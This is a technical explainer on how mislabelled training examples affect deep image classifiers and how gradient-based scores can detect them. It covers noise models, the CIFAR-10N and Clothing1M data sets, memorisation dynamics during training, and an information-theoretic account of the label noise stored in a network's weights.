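# Finding mislabelled training examples with gradients and influence scores, and how wrong labels harm deep networks

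## Wrong labels, the data sets that contain them, and the terms needed

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a data set. An image classifier learns from examples, each of which pairs an image with a label, the name of one class from a fixed list. Deep learning needs so many examples that the labels usually come from search engines, shop listings or paid workers labelling quickly, and some of them are wrong. A deep network trained long enough learns to predict even the wrong labels in its training set, which researchers call fitting or memorising them. This usually makes the network less accurate on new images.

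In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call the two broad responses to wrong labels model-centric and data-centric. Model-centric work changes the network or its training so that wrong labels do less damage. Data-centric work looks for the wrong labels so that someone can correct or remove them. A detector gives every training example a score, often computed from the gradient of the training loss, which has a very simple form for a classifier.

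### How a classifier learns from a label

A classifier with $K$ classes turns an image into $K$ raw scores, the logits $a_1, \dots, a_K$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The network's prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the given label $y$. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0.

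Gradient descent reduces the loss by adjusting the network's parameters $w$. Each step computes the gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w \ell$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, and training goes through the whole data set many times.

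The derivative with respect to the logits takes two lines. Putting the softmax into the loss gives

$$\ell = -a_y + \log \sum_j e^{a_j}$$

The derivative of $-a_y$ is $-1$ with respect to the logit of the labelled class and $0$ with respect to the others. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $a_k$ is $e^{a_k} / \sum_j e^{a_j}$, which is $p_k$. So the gradient at the logits is $p - y$, where $y$ is now the one-hot label, a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 everywhere else.

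Take three classes, cat, dog and ship, and an image of a cat for which the network's logits are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. What happens next depends on the label that the image carries:

| Given label | Loss | Gradient at the logits (cat, dog, ship) | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.41 | (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090) | 0.42 |
| dog | 1.41 | (0.665, −0.755, 0.090) | 1.01 |
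| ship | 2.41 | (0.665, 0.245, −0.910) | 1.15 |

With the label "dog", descent lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit. If descent moved the logits directly, one step with $\eta = 1$ would change the probabilities to 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09, and the network would now predict a dog. Real steps are far smaller and change the parameters instead, but they push the logits in the same direction.

The parameters get their gradients from this vector, $p - y$. *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues, 2020) notes that if the last layer multiplies the image's features $z$ by a matrix $U$ to produce the logits, the gradient for $U$ is $(p - y)z^T$. Backpropagation then carries the gradient to the earlier layers without using the label again. More generally, the gradient for any parameters is the sum over classes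 of $p_c - y_c$ times the gradient of logit $c$, an identity used in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The label therefore affects the gradient only through its difference from the prediction, which is why gradients can reveal a wrong label. The signal fades once the network has fitted the label, because $p - y$ is then close to zero, as it is for a correct label.

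### Kinds of wrong label, and images that are merely confusing

The usual mathematical description of label noise is a noise transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an image of true class $i$ carries the label $j$. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard versions. Under uniform noise (also called symmetric noise) with rate $\epsilon$ and $K$ classes, an image keeps its true label with probability $1 - \epsilon$ and receives each of the other labels with probability $\epsilon/(K-1)$. With ten classes and a rate of 40%, a cat is labelled as a dog 4.4% of the time, and as a ship equally often. People rarely mislabel images this way, because they would have to answer at random deliberately.

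Pair noise is a form of asymmetric noise in which some examples of one class are mislabelled as one similar class. Harutyunyan and colleagues use four such flips: truck to automobile, bird to airplane, deer to horse and cat to dog. Examples from the other six classes keep their correct labels, so flipping 40% of the labels in the four source classes makes only 16% of the labels wrong in a balanced ten-class set. A paper may report either percentage, so comparing results requires checking which one it uses. Other researchers define pair noise as swapping labels between two classes in both directions, or as relabelling examples of every class as the next class on the list, whether or not the two are alike.

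In both uniform and pair noise, the chance of each wrong label depends only on the image's true class, so a sharp photograph of a cat is as likely to be mislabelled as a blurred one. Human mistakes also depend on the particular image, and researchers call such noise instance-dependent. Wei and colleagues tested for this by dividing the images of each true class into five clusters by appearance and counting the labels that human annotators had given in each cluster. They then compared these counts with synthetic noise that had the same average transition matrix. The human labels differed between clusters far more than chance would explain ($p \approx 10^{-36}$). Instance-dependent noise also harms a network more. In the noisiest human version of a ten-class data set, plain cross-entropy training reached a test accuracy 9 points lower than with synthetic noise of the same matrix, although on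 a hundred-class set the gap was only about 1 point.

Web data contain both kinds of wrong label. *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2015) separates confusing noise, where the wrong label is a reasonable mistake, from pure random noise, where the text beside an image is unrelated to it. Its example of confusing noise is a group of similar-looking hoodies that sellers had described as windbreakers or jackets.

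An image can also be confusing without its label being wrong. Wei and colleagues found many photographs of a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but annotators tended to answer "man", and both are classes in the data set. Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, treat these as missing labels, because the fault lies in the rule that an image has one label. Other images have a single correct label but are hard to classify because the view is unusual or something covers the object.

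The central difficulty in detecting wrong labels is telling mislabelled images from hard ones. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and picked out the 1,892 images that every classifier got wrong. Of those on which human relabellers had reached a decision, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Failure by every classifier is therefore good evidence of a wrong label, but deleting all these images would still discard a correct label more than a third of the time.

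### The data sets

Much of the research on detecting wrong labels uses the same few image data sets. In the table, the sizes of the two CIFAR sets come from Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, and the error rates of the first three sets come from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021).

| Data set | Images | Classes | Wrong labels |
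|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 training, 10,000 test; handwritten digits | 10 | at least 0.15% of the test set |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test; 32×32 colour photographs | 10 | at least 0.54% of the test set |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test; 32×32 colour photographs | 100, in 20 superclasses | at least 5.85% of the test set |
| CIFAR-10N | the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled | 10 | 9.03%, 17.23% or 40.21%, by version |
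| CIFAR-100N | the CIFAR-100 training images, relabelled | 100 | 40.20% |
| Clothing1M | 1,000,000 noisy training images from online shops | 14 | about 38% |

MNIST needed almost no labelling work, because Census Bureau employees and high-school students copied set digits onto a form, and the digit they were asked to copy became the label. Errors occur where a writer copied the wrong digit or wrote it illegibly. The images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came from web searches for class names, and paid students removed those that did not match.

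CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N add new human labels to training images that already had official ones. Wei and colleagues collected them from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and count a label as wrong when it differs from the official one. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and all three agreed on 60% of the images. The "Aggregate" version uses their majority vote. "Random 1" uses the first submitted label, while "Random 2" and "Random 3" use the second and third, with 18.12% and 17.64% wrong. "Worst" uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one, so its errors are real human errors, but no annotator or sensible voting rule would have produced that many. For CIFAR-100N, a single worker chose one of 20 groups and then a class within it. The 40% of CIFAR-100N labels counted as wrong include some for images that fit two classes,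 such as a man holding a flatfish.

Clothing1M contains naturally occurring label errors. Xiao and colleagues collected clothing images with the sellers' text and labelled an image if its text contained keywords for exactly one class. They also corrected 72,409 labels by hand, and judged against the hand-corrected labels, 61.54% of the keyword labels were right. Some classes, such as knitwear and sweaters, are very hard to tell apart. Later papers round the noise rate to 40%.

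Northcutt and colleagues' figures for the original MNIST and CIFAR test sets are lower bounds because people checked only the images that an algorithm had flagged (100 in MNIST, 275 in CIFAR-10 and 2,235 in CIFAR-100). Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each flagged image, and it counted as an error if fewer than three of them accepted the given label. This gave 15 errors in MNIST, 54 in CIFAR-10 and 585 in CIFAR-100. *LEMoN* (2024), which presents a different detector, shows further mislabelled CIFAR images among those the algorithm had not flagged. Guo covers the whole CIFAR-10 test set, using a collection of about 50 human votes per image, and finds that the most common vote contradicts the label for 0.8% of images. Not all errors have an obvious correction, as a majority of workers agreed on the algorithm's alternative class for only 18 of the 54 errors that Northcutt and colleagues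 found in CIFAR-10.

Estimates of ImageNet's label error rate depend heavily on what counts as wrong. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in 5.8% of its validation images, then had experts examine a sample of the unflagged ones and raised the estimate to nearly 20%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the images and put the share of incorrect labels at about 12%. Most of the difference seems to come from images with several objects, which Northcutt and colleagues count as errors. Leaving those out lowers their estimate to roughly 11%.

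### Measuring a detector

A detector ranks the training examples from most to least suspect and flags those above a cut-off. Precision is the share of flagged examples whose labels are wrong. Recall is the share of all wrong labels that are flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision, so researchers also use two measures of the whole ranking. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average precision is the mean of the precision values obtained by setting the cut-off at each wrong label in turn.

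Suppose that three of ten labels are wrong and a detector ranks the wrong ones 1st, 3rd and 7th. Flagging the top three gives a precision and a recall of 2/3. There are 21 pairs of a wrong and a right label, and the wrong one ranks higher in 16 of them, so the AUC is 0.76. The average precision is the mean of 1/1, 2/3 and 3/7, or 0.70. If every right label is replaced with ten copies of itself, the AUC stays at 0.76, but the average precision falls to 0.41 because the second and third wrong labels now have ten times as many right ones ranked above them. Wrong labels are rare in most data sets, so it is easy to misread a high AUC as a sign that most of the top-ranked labels are wrong.

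All four measures require knowing which labels are wrong, and nobody knows this for a natural data set. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) includes a set of 224,316 chest X-rays for which even the type and amount of noise are unknown. Researchers therefore change some labels at random in a data set they believe to be clean, and keep a record of the changes that the detector never sees. This lets them choose the kind and rate of noise, but the errors are less realistic. Northcutt and colleagues describe a trade-off between artificial errors with a clean test set and natural errors with a noisy one, and Nguyen and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on idealised noise. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N are a compromise, because they contain human errors and have a reference label for every image.

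The reference labels also contain errors, and each one a detector finds counts as a false alarm. This hardly matters in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100, if the training labels are as faulty as the test labels, about 2,900 of the 50,000 were wrong before any noise was added. A perfect detector tested on CIFAR-100 with 20% uniform noise would then have a precision of only about 0.8.

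## What wrong labels do to a network as it trains

The gradient of a mislabelled image pushes the network towards the wrong class. But each training step averages the gradients of many images, and early in training the wrong labels' contributions mostly cancel out. A network therefore usually learns the correct pattern first and fits the errors later, and its accuracy on new images peaks in between.

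### Averaging the gradients of one class

A new network might give every class in a ten-class data set a probability of 0.1. The gradient at the logits is $p - y$ for each image, so its average over all the cats in the data set is $p - q$, where $q_k$ is the share of cats labelled $k$. With 20% uniform noise, 80% of the cats are labelled "cat" and 2.2% have each of the other nine labels. The average gradient is then 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 for the cat logit and 0.1 − 0.022 = +0.078 for every other logit. Gradient descent therefore raises the cat logit and lowers the rest, as it would with clean labels.

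| Labels of the cats | Cat | Dog | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| all correct | −0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 20% uniform noise | −0.7 | +0.078 | +0.078 |
| 80% uniform noise | −0.1 | +0.011 | +0.011 |
| 89% uniform noise | −0.01 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| 90% uniform noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% pair noise (cat to dog) | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 |

Uniform noise at rate $\epsilon$ changes the entry for the true class to $-(0.9 - \epsilon)$ and shrinks the others in proportion, so the average gradient gets shorter but keeps its direction. At 90% noise, all ten labels are equally common among the cats, so the labels contain nothing to learn. Pair noise changes the gradient's direction, so descent also raises the dog logit. The cat logit then leads by only 0.2, compared with 0.78 under 20% uniform noise.

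The average in the table matters because images of cats share many features. The gradient for the last layer is $(p - y)z^T$, where $z$ holds the image's features, so the contributions of thousands of images add up to that average on the features all cats share. Only one image contributes to the gradient on a feature unique to it, such as an odd background, so the network learns shared features much faster.

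Learning from the shared features stops when $p = q$. With 20% uniform noise, the network then gives every cat a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.022 for each other class, so it classifies all the cats correctly, including the mislabelled ones. The individual gradients still have a length of 0.21 for a correctly labelled cat and 1.26 for a mislabelled one, six times as much, but they cancel on average. On the cat logit, the correct labels contribute 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16 to the average gradient and the wrong ones contribute 0.2 × 0.8 = +0.16. From this point on, the loss can fall only if the network memorises examples through features that distinguish single images, and a large network has enough parameters to do so.

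Real training has no such sharp boundary, since some features belong to a handful of images and the network learns those at intermediate speed.

### Random labels and the order of learning

*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) tested how much a network can memorise by replacing every label in CIFAR-10 with a random class, so that the images contained no information about their labels. With the usual settings and only moderately longer training, standard networks still reached a training accuracy of 100% or close to it, while their test accuracy stayed at chance. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted those too, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A network's size therefore does not protect it from wrong labels. The same networks do well on clean data, so the capacity to memorise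 does not by itself prevent them from finding a general pattern.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* whether networks treat real data the same way as noise. They trained a network for a single epoch (one pass through the data) from many different random starting points and recorded how often it classified each example correctly. The network classified some real examples correctly almost every time and others almost never, while random examples differed much less. When some training labels were wrong, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted the noise, then declined. The researchers concluded that networks learn simple patterns first.

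In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020) proved that a linear classifier also goes through these two stages when it has many parameters relative to the number of examples. At first the gradient points roughly in the direction that separates the true classes. As the classifier fits the correctly labelled examples, their gradients shrink, and those of the mislabelled examples come to dominate.

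Liu and colleagues based a remedy on this result. They added a term to the loss that pulls each prediction towards a running average of the network's own earlier predictions, most of which date from before memorisation. Bae, Song and Jeong (2024), in *Stochastic Resetting Mitigates Latent Gradient Bias of SGD from Label Noise*, found that this raised test accuracy from 72.9% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10 with 60% uniform noise. The term's weight needs tuning, however, because reducing it from 7 to 1 on CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 45.9%.

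### Four phases of training

Feng and Tu (2021), in *Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks*, computed the mean gradients of the correctly labelled and mislabelled examples separately throughout training, and compared their sizes and directions. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on 4,000 MNIST images, and training passed through four phases.

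| Phase | Epochs | Mean gradients of correct and wrong labels | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–10 | correct labels' much larger; directions opposed | falls quickly |
| II | 10–70 | similar size; almost exactly opposite | stays low |
| III | 70–200 | similar size; partly aligned | rises |
| IV | from 200 | both weaker; directions opposed | stays high |

In phase I, the error on the mislabelled examples rises slightly, because a network that is learning what cats look like becomes less likely to label a mislabelled cat "dog". In phase II, the two gradients cancel, as worked out above. This phase ends when descent reaches a region where one direction lowers the loss on both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled examples. The training error then falls to zero during phase III. Feng and Tu saw similar behaviour on CIFAR-10, but the epochs at which the phases begin and end depend heavily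 on the network and the data.

The noise rate affects the later phases more than the early ones. The test error reached its minimum at about the same time at every noise rate, but fitting the whole training set took longer when more labels were wrong. The final test error increased almost linearly with the noise rate. The minimum test error stayed roughly the same at low noise rates, rose sharply beyond a threshold, and came close to the final error once more than 85% of the labels were wrong. Below the threshold, wrong labels therefore do little harm to a network stopped in phase II, and most of the harm comes from training it further.

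*On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) cites several theoretical settings in which memorising wrong labels barely affects test error, but notes that it substantially reduces accuracy in typical deep learning. The harm depends on how far the effect of a memorised label extends. If the network changes its prediction only for images very similar to the mislabelled one, few new images will be affected.

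### Accuracy lost by networks trained from scratch

Measurements by Harutyunyan and colleagues from 2020 show the cost for plain cross-entropy training. They are now history as far as absolute accuracy goes, since the networks started from random parameters and today's pretrained ones do much better on clean data. They remain useful because they cover many noise rates with one method. On MNIST with uniform noise, a small convolutional network reached these test accuracies, in per cent:

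| Training images | No noise | 50% | 80% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 94.3 | 71.8 | 27.0 | 10.3 |
| 10,000 | 98.4 | 93.1 | 69.9 | 13.4 |
| 48,000 | 99.2 | 97.2 | 87.2 | 13.2 |

Mislabelling half the images lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points when the network trains on all 48,000 images, and by more than 22 when it trains on 1,000. When 89% of the labels are wrong, accuracy is only just above chance even with the full set, as one would expect from the average gradient of −0.01.

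Wrong labels do harm beyond reducing the number of correct labels, so removing them can help. A network trained on 10,000 images with 50% noise, 5,000 of them correctly labelled, did slightly worse than one trained on 1,000 clean images.

CIFAR-10 is harder, and accuracy fell at lower noise levels. A ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, trained on 40,000 images reached 92.7% without noise, 85.2% with 20% uniform noise, 81.0% with 40%, 69.0% with 60% and 38.8% with 80%. On CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, it reached 44.9%. Each CIFAR-10 figure comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

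Pair noise at rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% gave overall accuracies of 90.0%, 88.1%, 87.2% and 81.8%. At the highest rate, only 16% of all labels were wrong, yet they did about as much harm as 40% uniform noise, so pair noise is not as mild, compared with uniform noise, as these figures make it look. If the whole loss of 11 points fell on the four source classes, each would lose 27 points, which someone who checks only the overall accuracy could easily miss.

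All these figures understate the harm memorisation can do. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained for up to 400 epochs but kept the version of the network that was most accurate on a validation set with the same kind of label noise as the training set. This is a form of early stopping, because a network that has memorised its training labels does worse on the validation labels too.

### When networks withstand massive noise

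Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept the clean examples of a data set and added many copies with random labels. On MNIST, test accuracy stayed above 90% with 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 89% of the labels were wrong. Harutyunyan and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 13.2% at the same rate of wrong labels.

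The amount of data accounts for most of this difference. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. After the dilution, a digit has roughly 66,000 labels for its true class and 60,000 for each of the others. The true class leads by 6,000, or 17 times the standard deviation of that lead. In the experiment of Harutyunyan and colleagues, each digit has about 4,800 images, with 528 labelled correctly and 475 given each wrong label. The lead is 53 with a standard deviation of 32, so a wrong class can come close to the true one by chance, and within a smaller group of similar images it will often be ahead. Rolnick and colleagues also found that the data set has to grow as the correct labels become more diluted.

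The design also limits memorising. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the diluted set contains each image about a hundred times with conflicting labels, and no network can fit them all. In an ordinary data set, where each image appears once with one label, a network can memorise every wrong label.

The type of noise also matters. Rolnick and colleagues found robustness even when errors favoured easily confused classes, but the true label must still be the most common one for images of its kind. Uniform noise over ten classes meets this condition at noise rates up to 90%, and pair noise only up to 50%. Human errors may violate this condition at much lower overall rates, because they concentrate on particular kinds of images, where most labels can be wrong.

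Finally, robustness depends on when training stops. Feng and Tu's minimum error supports the optimistic view that networks are robust to wrong labels over a wide range of noise rates, but their final error contradicts it. That robustness requires that correct labels are plentiful, the wrong ones are spread out and training ends before the network fits them, and few people who clean a data set can count on all three.

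### Why regularisation only delays memorisation

Regularisation methods keep a network from fitting its training set too closely. At each step, dropout switches off randomly chosen units and weight decay shrinks all parameters slightly, while augmentation alters the images, for example by cropping or mirroring them. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried dropout and weight decay on MNIST with 80% uniform noise, where an ideal network would agree with only 20% of its training labels. Both networks soon exceeded 20%, which they could do only by memorising wrong labels, and their accuracy on clean images suffered.

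Dropout, weight decay and augmentation don't distinguish wrong labels from right ones. Dropout makes it harder to store a mislabelled example in a few units, but the example still has a large gradient at every step, and with enough steps the network stores it across many units. Weight decay penalises the large parameters that memorising may require, but the same gradients work against the penalty. Augmentation multiplies the versions of an image, but every version keeps the wrong label and most of the details that identify the image. Moving a 32×32 crop by up to four pixels in each direction and mirroring it gives 162 versions, which take longer to fit than one image but are still few.

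Strengthening these measures eventually stops a network from fitting wrong labels, but it also keeps the network from learning rare images with correct labels. Moderate use can still help. Arpit and colleagues found that well-tuned regularisation, particularly dropout, hindered the fitting of noise without reducing accuracy on real data. When the network fits noise more slowly, there is more time to stop training at a good point.

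### The gradient bias, and returning to an earlier state

Bae and colleagues describe memorisation as a bias in the gradient. They split the gradient over the whole training set into two parts,

$$\nabla R = (1 - \tau)\,\nabla R_{\text{correct}} + \tau\,\nabla R_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $\tau$ is the noise rate and the two terms on the right are the mean gradients of the correctly and wrongly labelled examples. The second part is the bias. In their experiments it grew relative to the first as the noise rate increased and as training went on, so the total gradient tilted more and more towards fitting the errors.

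The two parts of the gradient were nearly perpendicular throughout training, whereas Feng and Tu had found them opposed at first and aligned later. Bae and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks like Feng and Tu's and traced the difference to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values using the statistics of the current batch. With batch normalisation, the two parts stayed close to perpendicular, especially in wider networks. Without it, the angle between them changed during training. It is not known why batch normalisation has this effect. The four phases are therefore a less reliable guide to the direction of the gradients in modern convolutional networks, although both studies found that the weight of the wrong labels grows.

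A small data set biases the gradient too, even if every label is correct, because the average over a few examples differs from the average over all possible images. This fits the MNIST results above, where noise did far more damage with 1,000 images than with 48,000.

As a remedy, Bae and colleagues use stochastic resetting, a method from the physics of random searches. Training runs normally until the validation loss has not improved for a fixed number of steps. The parameters with the lowest validation loss become the checkpoint. At every later step, the network returns to the checkpoint with a small probability, 0.001 in the main experiments. Any later parameters with a lower validation loss become the new checkpoint.

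The argument for resetting starts from a particle that moves at random along a line and looks for a target at distance $L$. With drift $v$ towards the target, diffusion $D$ (the strength of the random motion) and resets at rate $\gamma$, the mean time to reach the target is

$$T(\gamma) = \frac{e^{s} - 1}{\gamma}, \qquad \text{where } s = \frac{L\,(\sqrt{v^2 + 4\gamma D} - v)}{2D}$$

For $L = D = 1$ and a drift of 1, the search takes 1 unit of time without resets and 0.86 with resets at $\gamma = 1$. If the drift is only 0.2, the same resets cut the time from 5 to 1.47. Resets help when the drift is weak compared with the random motion, so that $Lv/2D$ is below 1. In training, wrong labels weaken the drift towards good parameters, and small batches increase the randomness. Resetting should therefore help most with noisy labels and small batches, and in the experiments it did. The formula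 is more of an analogy than a proof because, as Bae and colleagues acknowledge, a particle's search time has no direct connection to a network's accuracy.

With plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, resetting raised test accuracy from 84.8% to 90.0% at 20% uniform noise, from 80.8% to 86.3% at 40%, and from 72.9% to 79.5% at 60%. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, it raised accuracy from 46.7% to 56.0%. The runs without resetting also kept the parameters with the lowest validation loss, so these are gains over early stopping. Resetting did not improve Liu and colleagues' method when that method was well tuned, presumably because both counter the same bias.

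Bae and colleagues also tried resetting only part of a network. In a small convolutional network, resetting the last layers worked better than resetting everything, and resetting the earlier layers did not help. This suggests that most of the memorising happens in the last layers, which agrees with earlier findings, summarised by Harutyunyan, that early layers learn useful features even from noisy labels. But in the larger ResNet-34, resetting the whole network worked better.

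### Fine-tuned pretrained networks

Most image classifiers today start from a network that has already learned from a large collection such as ImageNet, and training only adapts it to the new classes. One might hope that such a network would rely on its good features and ignore the errors. Li and colleagues tested two pretrained networks, the vision transformer ViT-S and the convolutional ConvNeXt-T. After 40 epochs with weight decay, random crops and mirroring, both predicted 99–100% of the wrong human labels in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Their final test accuracies, in per cent, were:

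| Training labels | Wrong | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0% | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | 9.0% | 94.6 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10N Random 1 | 17.2% | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 20% | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | 40.2% | 72.1 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 60% | 48.1 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0% | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 20% | 84.8 | 85.1 |
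| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 68.9 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 60% | 54.1 | 55.1 |

At 60% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, these networks did much worse than the ResNet-34 of Harutyunyan and colleagues, which reached 69.0% even without pretraining. This is probably because Li and colleagues deliberately trained far past the peak in test accuracy and kept the last version, while the ResNet-34 benefited from early stopping. At this noise rate, a network that gave each new image the label of the most similar training image would be right about 40% of the time, and the fully trained networks were not much better.

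Pretraining does help if training stops early enough. Bae and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a smaller vision transformer, on the "Worst" labels of CIFAR-10N and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Its accuracy was 55.4% when training started from random parameters and 85.9% when it started from pretrained ones. On CIFAR-100N, the accuracies were 28.6% and 63.8%.

Li and colleagues used weight decay that was too weak to make much difference. With their settings for ViT-S on CIFAR-10, it shrinks the parameters by less than 2% over the whole run. The number of training steps had a clearer effect. In 40 epochs on the "Worst" labels, ViT-S fitted 99.6% of the wrong labels with batches of 64 images, but only 91.6% with batches of 256, which give a quarter as many steps.

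How soon a network fits an error also depends on how plausible the error is. Li and colleagues trained ViT-S on photographs of 1,000 species with 40% of the labels wrong. In one version the wrong label was a random species, and in the other a fixed related one. These are the shares of wrong labels that the network predicted, in per cent:

| Wrong label | Epoch 2 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 40 |
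|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random species | 0.2 | 5.2 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| related species | 22.6 | 59.6 | 95.1 | 99.6 | 100 |

With random species, there is a clear period in training when the network has learned from the data but fitted hardly any errors, but there is no such period with related species. Some of the early agreement with the wrong labels may arise because a network that has seen little data mixes up similar species anyway. But the averaged gradient also pushes the network towards the related species from the first step, as it did towards "dog" in the cat example. The final test accuracy was 59.0% with random species and 49.7% with related ones. Stopping early therefore protects less well against plausible mistakes, which are the kind people tend to make.

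## How much label noise the weights have stored

A network can match a randomly wrong label only by luck or because its weights have stored information about that label. Information theory measures this information in bits. Researchers can use the amount to calculate how many training labels the network must get wrong, and to bound the gap between its performance on training data and on new data.

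### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a random quantity measures how uncertain its value is. If a label is class $k$ with probability $q_k$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(y) = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a label equally likely to be any of ten classes has 3.32 bits, and a label that is certain has none. The conditional entropy $H(y \mid x)$ is the average uncertainty about $y$ that remains once $x$ is known.

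Suppose someone knows the true class of every image and the type and rate of the noise, but has not seen the labels. With uniform noise at rate $\epsilon$, their uncertainty about each label is

$$H(y \mid x) = H(\epsilon) + \epsilon \log_2 (K-1)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the probability that the label is wrong, and $H(\epsilon)$ is the entropy of whether it is wrong. The second term is the uncertainty about which of the $K-1$ wrong labels it is. With ten classes and a noise rate of 80%, the sum is 0.72 + 0.8 × 3.17 = 3.26 bits, almost as much as for a completely random label.

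Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. The stored label noise is the mutual information between the weights $w$ and all the training labels $\mathbf{y}$, given all the training images $\mathbf{x}$:

$$I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) = H(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) - H(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}, w)$$

This quantity measures how much knowing the trained weights would help the person in the example guess the labels. The weights count as random because they depend on the labels, the starting parameters and the order of the batches.

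If every label is correct and follows from its image, $I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$ is zero however much the network has learned, because the images leave no uncertainty about the labels. If every label can be reconstructed from the weights, $I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$ equals $H(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST with 80% uniform noise, that is about 195,000 bits, or 24 kilobytes, which even a small network can store.

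### Why the loss rewards storing noise

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, split the expected cross-entropy loss over the training set into four terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = H(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}, \theta) + I(\theta; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}, w) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}, w) \,\|\, f(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}, w)\big) - I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}, \theta)$$

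Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown process that generates images and labels, and $f$ for the network's predicted probabilities.

- The first term is the uncertainty about the labels that remains even for someone who knows the process.
- The second is what the labels reveal about the process but the weights have failed to capture.
- The third is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero when the network makes the best possible use of the information in its weights.
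- The fourth is the stored label noise, and it is the only term with a minus sign.

Harutyunyan and colleagues treat the process as fixed, so $\theta$ and the second term drop out:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = H(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) - I(w; \mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}, w) \,\|\, f(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}, w)\big)$$

Their paper has $p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$ in the last term, which must be a slip. If a network has memorised every label with full confidence, its loss is zero, but the term as written would be infinite.

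In the MNIST case, a network that stores no noise does best by giving the true digit a probability of 0.2 and each other digit 0.089. Its loss is then 3.26 bits per image, or 2.26 in the natural-logarithm units that training software usually reports. The network can lower its training loss further only by storing noise, and each stored bit can lower the total loss over the training set by one bit.

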